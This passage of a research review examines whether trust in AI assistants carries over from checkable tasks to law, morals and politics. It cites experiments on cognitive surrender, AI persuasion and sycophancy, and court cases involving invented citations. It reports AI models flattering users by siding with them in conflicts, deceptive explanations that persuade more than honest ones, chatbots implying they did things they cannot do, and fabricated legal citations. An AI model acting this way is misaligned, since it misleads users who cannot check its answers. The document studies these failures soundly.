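|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's politics, accurate | 75 | 33% |
| Shares the participant's politics, guessing | 69 | 30% |
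| Has different politics, accurate | 63 | 24% |
| Has different politics, guessing | 56 | 13% |

Participants noticed accuracy, but they rated a like-minded source who was guessing above an accurate one with different politics. Ratings followed the same pattern in a second experiment with 101 people, but those participants did not significantly prefer to consult the like-minded guesser over the accurate source. Both experiments continued only with the roughly 60% of starters who could reliably say which sources were similar to them, so the effect may be weaker among people who pay less attention.

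This spillover is from values to a skill that anyone can check. The worry about AI is the reverse, that trust in a checkable skill will spread to values, and Marks and colleagues found little sign of that. Accuracy about shapes had no overall effect on how similar to themselves participants rated a source. Among like-minded sources, they rated the accurate one slightly more similar, by about 4 points out of 100 in both experiments. However, the researchers never asked participants whether a source had good political judgement, and people could respect an adviser's views on politics without feeling that the adviser is like them.

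*Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* reports more recent experiments on expert opinion about abortion. When people didn't know an expert's views, they gave more weight to relevant training and experience than to poor cues such as height. Once they knew the views, agreement with the expert affected their judgement more than twice as much as the expert having a relevant academic background. They trusted experts who agreed with them more than experts who disagreed, even when the ones who agreed had a background in mechanical engineering and little experience.

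If users judge AI in the same way, they may trust an assistant's answer on rent caps mainly because it matches what they already believe, whatever the assistant's record in mathematics. They might also overrate the code of an assistant that shares their politics. Neither study tested AI advisers, and people may not think of an AI as having politics.

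## Experiments on advice that people cannot check

In recent experiments, people often accept what a chatbot tells them on matters of judgement, although research from before ChatGPT suggests that people are warier of algorithms on such matters. If that wariness kept people who trust an AI assistant with code from wanting its opinion on a contract, a moral dilemma or a rent cap, there would be little over-deference on such questions to explain.

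### Distrust of algorithms on subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective. People believed that algorithms lacked the abilities that subjective tasks require, a belief the researchers consider mistaken. The four online lab studies included more than 1,400 people, and the two field studies included more than 56,000.

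This is a problem for the claim that trust transfers. If people think skill with numbers is irrelevant to choosing a partner, a system's success in mathematics shouldn't make them trust its dating advice.

But researchers easily reduced this distrust of algorithms by making the same task seem more objective. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes a test with two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One simply mentioned the algorithm, while the other claimed that objective, quantifiable data is the best basis for choosing whom to date. People were more likely to click on the second. Clicking shows interest in the advice, but it doesn't show that people would follow it. Still, an assistant that answers a question about rent caps with a page of statistics might make a value judgement seem like a calculation.

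In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a shorter article for marketers, Castelo and colleagues add that companies can increase trust by showing that an algorithm's abilities are relevant to the task. An algorithm's record in mathematics might make a shop owner trust its advice on contract law more if the owner sees the subject as applied logic, but not if the owner sees it as a matter of fairness.

Subjectivity can't be the only reason people distrust algorithms. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions, and preferred doctors who did not consult them. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, so people may also be reacting to the high stakes.

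All these findings predate ChatGPT, so participants weren't judging a system that could explain and defend its advice in conversation. A newer study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), compared an objective task with a more subjective one. In the objective task, participants reviewed a simulated system that found objects in images. Those who also corrected the boxes it drew around the objects trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. In the subjective task, participants adjusted a list of the words that best revealed a text's topic, and this had no such effect.

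Over time, participants also came to think that the image system was getting worse and the text system was getting better, although the accuracy of both stayed constant. Their rising opinion of the text system resembles that of the user in the probability model, who counts every error she misses as a success and so trusts the assistant more the longer she uses it. However, the two tasks differed in more than subjectivity, since one used images and the other text.

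Honeycutt and colleagues tested systems that classify images and text, so their results don't show whether people distrust chatbots on subjective questions. The chatbot experiments below don't show this either, because none compares the same people's trust in one chatbot on subjective and objective questions. Someone could change her vote because of a chatbot and still trust it less on politics than on arithmetic.

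### Accepting answers without checking them

People sometimes don't check an AI's answer even when they easily could. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20p, but then the notebook would cost £2.20 and the pair £2.40. The pen costs 10p, and anyone can confirm this by adding up the prices.

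In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short explanation. Participants decided whether to open the chat and what to answer.

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful with something at stake. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The percentages are the shares of puzzles that participants answered correctly:

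| Experiment | Without AI | Chatbot available and right | Chatbot available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when the chat stayed closed, opening the chat raised accuracy by about 46 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 27 when the chatbot was wrong.

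People who opened the chat followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of them probably gave the same tempting answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help one think. They add that surrender isn't necessarily irrational. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it answered about 51% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46% for those without it. Participants also had no reason to expect that researchers had told a familiar kind of chatbot to make mistakes. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of unchecked acceptance than of excessive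 trust.

The mismatch was clearer in people's confidence. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence by about 12 points, from 65% to 77%, while accuracy rose by only about 5 points. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Incentives and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, but they also improved people's own reasoning. With incentives and feedback, wrong chatbot answers lowered people's accuracy by 19 points compared with working without AI. In the group that had neither, the drop was 12 points. Participants did better overall, but there is no sign that the chatbot's mistakes did less harm. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters for the shop owner, who has plenty of money at stake in her contract but isn't told after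 each legal answer whether it was right.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another experiment, in which AI advice made people less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. For the shop owner, not knowing the answer would be a good reason to call a lawyer.

The results from these puzzles don't show that trust carries over from one field to another. Participants may have relied on the chatbot because the puzzles are close to arithmetic and it has a good record at that kind of task, or they may have wanted to save effort. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent and confident answers as authoritative, but they never varied the fluency. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers. In the first experiment, a person one standard deviation above average in trust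 had about 3.5 times the odds of following one. But participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have affected the ratings.

### AI behind a human adviser

Many people will get AI advice on law or medicine through a professional who uses it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, simulated this with 157 participants, who each asked an academic adviser to plan a semester of courses. The answer depends on rules that the client may not know, as it does when interpreting a contract.

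In some versions, the adviser didn't notice that one of the courses wasn't allowed. An AI assistant then caught the mistake, either because the adviser asked it to check the plan or because it was monitoring the conversation automatically. In other versions there was no AI, or no mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the adviser again, but they didn't trust the AI more for catching it. Seeing the AI succeed therefore didn't raise trust in it even for the same task, which counts against the idea that people give AI credit for whatever they see it do well. The evidence is modest because the experiment split 157 people across six versions, about 26 in each, and could have missed a moderate increase in trust. Participants also never dealt with the AI directly. A shop owner who talks to an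 assistant every day may give it more credit for its successes than a client who only sees it correct her lawyer.

Kim and colleagues also cite Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), who showed that trust can spread between the stages of a task when users can evaluate some stages but not others. For example, a user who confirms that an assistant has quoted a clause correctly might then trust its interpretation of that clause. The result supports the claim that trust transfers from checkable to uncheckable work, although the transfer is within a single task instead of between fields as far apart as code and law.

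### Advice on personal conflicts

On moral questions, people may trust an adviser because it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The forum had blamed the writer of every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

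The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat each participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

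Participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at about 2 points and 1.5 points. The format may explain part of this gap between real and imagined conflicts. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them use a live assistant. People may also have firmer views about a quarrel they actually had.

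These figures compare an AI that always takes the user's side with one that always opposes the user. Without a neutral chatbot or a group that received no advice, they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. They also cover only what people said they would do, and nobody recorded whether they apologised. The live experiment can't show that the agreeable chatbot made people too sure of themselves, because nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts and some of them may have been right.

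The trust ratings are especially relevant to the shop owner. Cheng and colleagues measured two kinds of trust separately. Performance trust is the belief that the AI is capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust is the belief that it has qualities such as integrity, honesty and consideration for others. These are the differences between the agreeable and the critical AI:

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Live chat about a real conflict |
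|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Moral trust | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Agreement on a moral question therefore raised people's opinion of the AI's competence about as much as their opinion of its character. Similarly, Marks and colleagues found that participants overestimated how good sources who shared their politics were at a task involving shapes. In both experiments, agreement about values affected judgements of ability. The worry about AI depends on the reverse effect, in which evidence of ability makes people trust an adviser's values, and neither experiment shows that.

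The researchers randomly assigned people to the agreeable or the critical AI, so the AI's record on other tasks can't explain the difference between the two groups. Warmth doesn't explain the change in people's moral judgements either. In the imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied whether the AI sounded like a close friend or a machine, and this did not affect how strongly participants believed they were in the right.

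However, participants described the agreeable chatbot with words such as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the critical one. They may have already believed that AI is impartial. That belief could have come from AI's success in mathematics, from science fiction, or from the fact that a chatbot has no stake in the quarrel. The experiments didn't test where it came from.

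People's reliance on AI in ethical decisions could also depend on whether its recommendation matches their values, according to work by Narayanan and others (2023) cited by Kim and colleagues. Someone who accepts moral advice only when it fits her existing views isn't deferring much, but she may become more certain of those views.

### Political arguments

Political persuasion is a harder test, because the AI has to move people away from what they already think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

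The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, each of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI models moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

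The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Some may have guessed, since the AI sent about 294 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. But the models persuaded people without being introduced as AI, let alone as AI that is good at mathematics, so an AI doesn't seem to need a reputation to be persuasive.

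Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to the amount of information. They had some of the AI models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. These models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

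Limiting the AI changed the length, the speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The researchers offer several reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, so that apparent effort persuades them regardless of what the arguments say.

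This research gives some of the clearest evidence that people can't check what an AI tells them about policy. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They could have looked up many of the claims, but checking 37 of them in a 14-minute conversation is hardly practical, so a reader may be unable to check an answer even when each sentence in it is easy to check.

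A change of opinion on policy isn't an error in itself, because policy positions have no ground truth and good arguments ought to change people's minds. Over-deference is easier to establish for the false claims, because they should have persuaded people less than the true ones but did not.

The fourth experiment measured what people did as well as what they thought. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The money was real, but a decision about £1 is little evidence of whether someone would cancel a contract or change their vote.

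Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, unless the person acts on it at once. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

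The AI models also had instructions to persuade. An ordinary assistant doesn't have these when someone asks it about rent caps, and it might list arguments on both sides. A reader who gets 20 claims for each side may not change their opinion at all.

Other experiments suggest that the content and form of an answer affect how persuasive it is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier research by Hackenburg and others, in which factual detail increased persuasion more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual did, though it notes that another study found a larger benefit from tailoring. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an AI told participants whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, with or without a reason. Deceptive systems that gave reasons were more convincing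 than honest ones. An explanation can therefore make a false answer more believable to someone who cannot check it.

Moral advice may have a similar but limited influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett, titled *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance.

### How a record in mathematics could still matter

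None of these experiments varied what participants knew about the AI's record of success in another field. They show that agreement, explanations and a large number of claims can change people's minds without such a record, but they don't show that a record has no effect.

A record might affect whether people ask for advice in the first place. The experiments on persuasion and personal conflicts would miss this, because the researchers decided who talked to the AI. In everyday use, an assistant's influence depends on both steps:

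$$\text{average influence}=P(\text{person asks})\times\text{average effect on those who ask}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant's legal answer moves everyone who reads it by 10 points, whatever they think of its code. If fixing a shop owner's invoices raises the chance that she asks it about her contract from 20% to 60%, its average influence on people like her triples from 2 points to 6. This happens because more of them ask, even though the answers are no more convincing.

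Shaw and Nave let people choose whether to consult the chatbot, and those who trusted AI more opened the chat more often. An experiment on transfer from code to law could offer a similar choice. After one group had watched the assistant repair programs, all participants would face the same contract question and could either ask the assistant or pay part of their fee for a lawyer's opinion. Everyone who asked the assistant would get the same answer, so the wording could not explain any difference between the groups in how many followed it. The researchers would also have to account for how watching the repairs changes who asks the assistant.

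Giving some participants a short, plain version of the answer and others a long, fluent one would show whether the writing affects their trust more than the assistant's track record does, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. For instance, a long answer might impress only people who already think the assistant is clever.

Shaw told Dolan that next, he and Nave want to study cognitive surrender in natural settings with higher stakes, such as medicine, law and education.

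## Surveys, usage records and court cases

Surveys give the broadest view of what people ask AI systems outside experiments. For Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew questioned 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. About half (49%) said they use chatbots. Pew asked those users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" These are some of the results:

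| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (people with jobs only) | 63% | 38% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |

The list didn't include law, politics, mathematics or code, although tasks at work could involve any of them. Someone who once asked about a headache counts the same as someone who consults a chatbot about every symptom. None of the published questions covers how much people trust chatbots on each subject, so the answers can't show whether people who use AI heavily for code trust it more on news or law.

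Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of enthusiasm either. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report from the same survey that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. But adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves. These figures compare age groups, so among young people, those who use chatbots most may still be the most optimistic.

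Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. In a Pew survey, 45% of non-users said a major reason they didn't use chatbots was that they didn't trust them to give accurate information, and another 30% called this a minor reason. Conversation records and surveys of users therefore leave out many of the people with the least trust.

Most users (58%) said chatbots make them more informed, and 10% said chatbots make them less informed. The 58% may be right, but users who never notice wrong answers would also feel well informed. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 American adults in July and August. Only 20% said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, though some may have been thinking of fake pictures rather than chatbot answers. While 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, only 22% expected AI to make it easier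 to know what information about the government is true.

### Telling transfer from enthusiasm

Suppose a survey did find that people who use AI for code trust its legal answers more. They might simply like AI in general. Researchers can adjust for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things are related among people who are alike in a third:

$$r_{CL\cdot G}=\frac{r_{CL}-r_{CG}\,r_{LG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CG}^2)(1-r_{LG}^2)}}$$

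Here C is how much a person uses AI for code, L is trust in its legal answers, and G is general enthusiasm for AI. Each r on the right is the ordinary correlation between two of them. In a hypothetical survey where enthusiasm correlates at 0.5 with coding use and at 0.6 with trust in legal answers, enthusiasm alone can produce a correlation of 0.30 between coding use and legal trust. If the measured correlation were 0.30, the partial correlation would be zero. If it were 0.50, the partial correlation would be about 0.29.

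Adjusting for enthusiasm about AI can also remove part of the transfer being measured. If a shop owner became enthusiastic about AI because it repaired her invoicing program, her enthusiasm is part of how trust spread from code to law. A single survey can't show whether people became enthusiastic before or after they began using AI for code. Surveying the same people at both times could at least measure how enthusiastic they were beforehand.

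### How trust differs between fields

People distinguish between uses of AI. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, while 44% expected positive effects in medical care. These are expectations about AI's effects, though, and someone can expect AI to improve hospitals without believing a chatbot's diagnosis.

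*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes a randomised experiment that measured trust in different fields. The 1,491 participants came from a panel that represents American adults, and took part in March and April 2024. One group read short news excerpts about AI advances in linguistics, medicine and dating, while the other read about non-AI advances in the same fields. After each excerpt, participants rated on a 5-point scale how much they agreed with "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided."

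| Field | AI excerpt | Non-AI excerpt | How much lower trust in AI was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations |
| Linguistics | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 standard deviations |

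The gap in dating was about five times as large as the gap in medicine, whereas the three gaps should be similar if people judged AI as a whole. The researchers' summary for a wider audience, Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, suggests that AI can feel unnatural in relationships but may offer medical solutions that humans wouldn't think of.

The size of each gap depends heavily on the excerpts, because each field had only one pair. For dating, participants compared a product that acts as a romantic partner with a scientific finding about hormones. Trusting the product might mean being willing to confide in it, while trusting the finding means believing it is true. An excerpt about software that suggests compatible partners might have produced a much smaller gap.

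The researchers also asked participants how afraid and how excited they felt, how well they understood the advance and how much they thought it could benefit humanity. Differences in these four answers statistically account for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in linguistics. But participants gave all their answers at about the same time, so distrust may have lowered their view of the benefits instead of the other way round.

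The size of the gaps did not depend on how much participants already knew about AI. This is weak evidence about heavy users, because the question measured awareness rather than use, and only 49 of the 744 people in the AI group put themselves in the top two of five levels.

The experiment doesn't test whether trust spreads from one field to another, because everyone in the AI group read about all three AI advances. To find out whether reading about GPT-4's skill with language changed trust in companion chatbots, the researchers would have needed another group that read only about the chatbots.

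Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) cite two other comparisons. Ploug and colleagues found that the qualities that matter most for trust in AI differ between healthcare, finance and law. Grankvist and colleagues found that people judge AI's role differently in healthcare, finance, education and the workplace, although some preferences recur in all four.

Kim and colleagues then repeated their academic advice experiment in a medical setting. They asked 166 people to imagine being patients and watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. As with the course advisers, mistakes lowered people's opinion of the technician, but trust in the AI that helped correct the mistakes changed comparatively little.

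### Conversations that hand over a judgement

The most detailed published analysis of how users hand over judgement to AI assistants comes mainly from Anthropic, a developer that can see what its users ask. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors are at the University of Toronto.

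They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning the potential for a conversation to lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, a mild case is a user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion. In a moderate case, the user regularly relies on Claude to decide what is right, for example by asking whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude.

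Severe cases of users handing over value judgements to the AI occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers took a closer look at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe cases. If these were all such cases in the sample, they made up about 0.5% of it. Users most often wanted a verdict on someone in their lives, their own behaviour or whether a relationship could work. They rarely disputed the answer.

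Users handed over decisions or actions most often about personal relationships, then careers, and less often about legal matters. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The rates differed greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with about 5% on society and culture, 5% on health, and under 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations.

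These figures don't show that people defer less to Claude on code. The researchers classed help with technical tasks as harmless, so a programmer who accepts every line without reading it would normally add nothing to the software rate. The 8% also includes conversations in which Claude wrongly confirmed a user's beliefs, as well as those in which the user asked it to decide.

The ratings are approximate. Claude models assigned them on a four-level scale, and more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating. That measure counts a mild rating as matching a moderate one, but the rates by subject depend on the difference between mild and moderate. An earlier screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

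The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs or on advice they later regretted, but no sign that Claude had actually distorted anyone's values. They could detect such effects only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation, so they would have missed a user who came to regret a moral judgement months later.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This increase would be expected if better coding led people to trust Claude on personal matters, but the researchers can't say what caused it, and the kinds of users who submitted ratings may have changed from month to month. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models on such ratings could make them more common.

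These records are hard to use for studying transfer, mainly because the researchers analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy. They can't tell whether a person who asked about her marriage had earlier used the same assistant to repair code. Anthropic could in principle check whether users ask Claude for more legal or moral judgements after it has helped them with code. But an increase wouldn't necessarily show transfer, because people who become more comfortable with chatbots might use them for more of everything.

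Outside researchers have much less data. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) note in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* that many datasets of realistic use are proprietary. They used WildChat, an open collection of over a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot based on OpenAI's models. Only 6.7% of a random sample of its prompts concerned code, compared with the 40% of Claude conversations that concerned software. The measured share of questions on any subject therefore depends heavily on whose records researchers can get.

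Of 11,429 WildChat conversations about Python programming, O'Brien and colleagues found 450 in which the user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked, such as opening a web page. The chatbot openly refused in only a minority of these cases, and sometimes responded as if it had complied. Some users may have been testing it, and many current assistants can open web pages. But even in a field where answers are easy to check, some people seem to have misjudged what the system could do, and its replies often didn't correct them.

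### Invented citations in court

Court cases show what can happen when people act on AI output without checking it. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes the two court opinions that followed. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer's response contained another false citation, and a later brief cited another nonexistent case.

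The lawyer admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. He said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. More rounds of review add little evidence when the reviewer tends to repeat the writer's mistakes, as with the blind follower in Goldman's formula.

Checking a few citations by hand would probably have been enough to find an invented case. If he had looked up five of the 60 at random, he would have had a 75% chance of finding at least one. With ten, the chance would have been about 95%.

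In February 2026, the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She said the court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing" but objected to his repeated refusal to verify the results.

The judge found that the lawyer knew his method was very likely to produce faulty citations. If she was right, he relied on the AI without believing it was accurate, perhaps because checking was tedious. The case may therefore not be an example of excessive trust, although it first looks like one.

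Another New York case, *LiveVideo*, is even weaker evidence of trust, because a lawyer who hasn't read a brief can't have judged its accuracy. *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), an account by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a brief that still contained an AI tool's remark, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". A magistrate judge found that the plaintiff's lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. In June 2026, another judge ordered sanctions over later filings, nearly all of which had features such as invented cases or formatting copied from an AI tool.

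Officials have made the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of such cases that includes *Payne v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided on 5 May 2026. The case involved two invented citations and two misrepresented ones, and Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The court overturned the trial court's order, sent the case back, and imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it. Two weeks earlier, a Québec court had annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In both disputes, the decision-maker had accepted false citations, so readers of an official decision can't assume that anyone checked its sources.

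### Mistakes that nobody records

Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the count at 712 at the end of 2025.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and he told Robert that better AI tools largely explain the decline. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent quarters. He has now recorded 1,390 cases for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and 944 for earlier years. The count for earlier years has grown by over 200 since the end of 2025.

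Charlotin doesn't consider the total large. The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. He includes a case only if a court discusses the use of AI and, with a few exceptions, finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. He doesn't try to count all uses of AI in court, or all false citations.

Court records are more likely to show AI mistakes that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up the cases in a brief, and a judge can quickly confirm that a case doesn't exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes police testimony that ChatGPT made up, which someone could also check against the trial record. But if an AI assistant recommends a weak argument over a strong one and the client loses, the court will probably record only the loss.

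Suppose AI causes 1,000 invented citations and 1,000 bad judgements a year, and courts identify half of the invented citations and 2% of the bad judgements. Even a database that accepted both kinds of error would then contain 500 invented citations and only 20 bad judgements. If better models halved the number of invented citations while wider use doubled the number of bad judgements, the recorded total would fall from 520 to 290 while the true total rose from 2,000 to 2,500.

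Some errors fall between the verifiable and the unverifiable. The blogger Markus Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that his filing attributed made-up quotations to real cases. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Checking only whether the cases existed would not have revealed either error. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees, so he probably knew the risk.

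Many of the people in these cases have no lawyer to check the AI's output. On his blog, Simon Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for a centre at Stanford Law School and found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. She points out that most people in the United States can't afford a lawyer. They may use AI because it is the only help available, even if they don't trust it much. The shop owner is in a similar position, except that no opposing lawyer will read the advice she acts on, and no court will hear of it if she pays a penalty she didn't owe.

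A case is evidence of transfer only if the person trusted the AI on law because it had succeeded at something else. None of the accounts above mentions such a reason. Courts have little reason to ask why a lawyer trusted the tool, because lawyers must verify citations regardless. Some lawyers used products made for legal work, which they might have trusted because of the maker's name. In several of Charlotin's entries from April 2026, the tool is a LexisNexis product or CoCounsel.

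The explanations that lawyers do give may also be unreliable, since they are trying to avoid punishment. One lawyer in New York, whom the court fined $1,500 over two invented cases, blamed viruses and malware on his computer. He would have been claiming transfer if he had said, for example, that he trusted the assistant because it had repaired his firm's billing software.

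## Trials of ways to match trust to the task

A lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee filed made-up quotations, so knowing about a risk doesn't always lead people to check. Researchers have tried other remedies, such as making people think before they accept an answer, showing them the system's confidence level, teaching them where it fails, and giving them sources to check. Some work only if somebody already has the right answers to similar questions, which rules them out for value judgements.

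### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement when someone makes a decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a medical diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such steps stop people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. In their online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

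In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs made them decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove:

| Design | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
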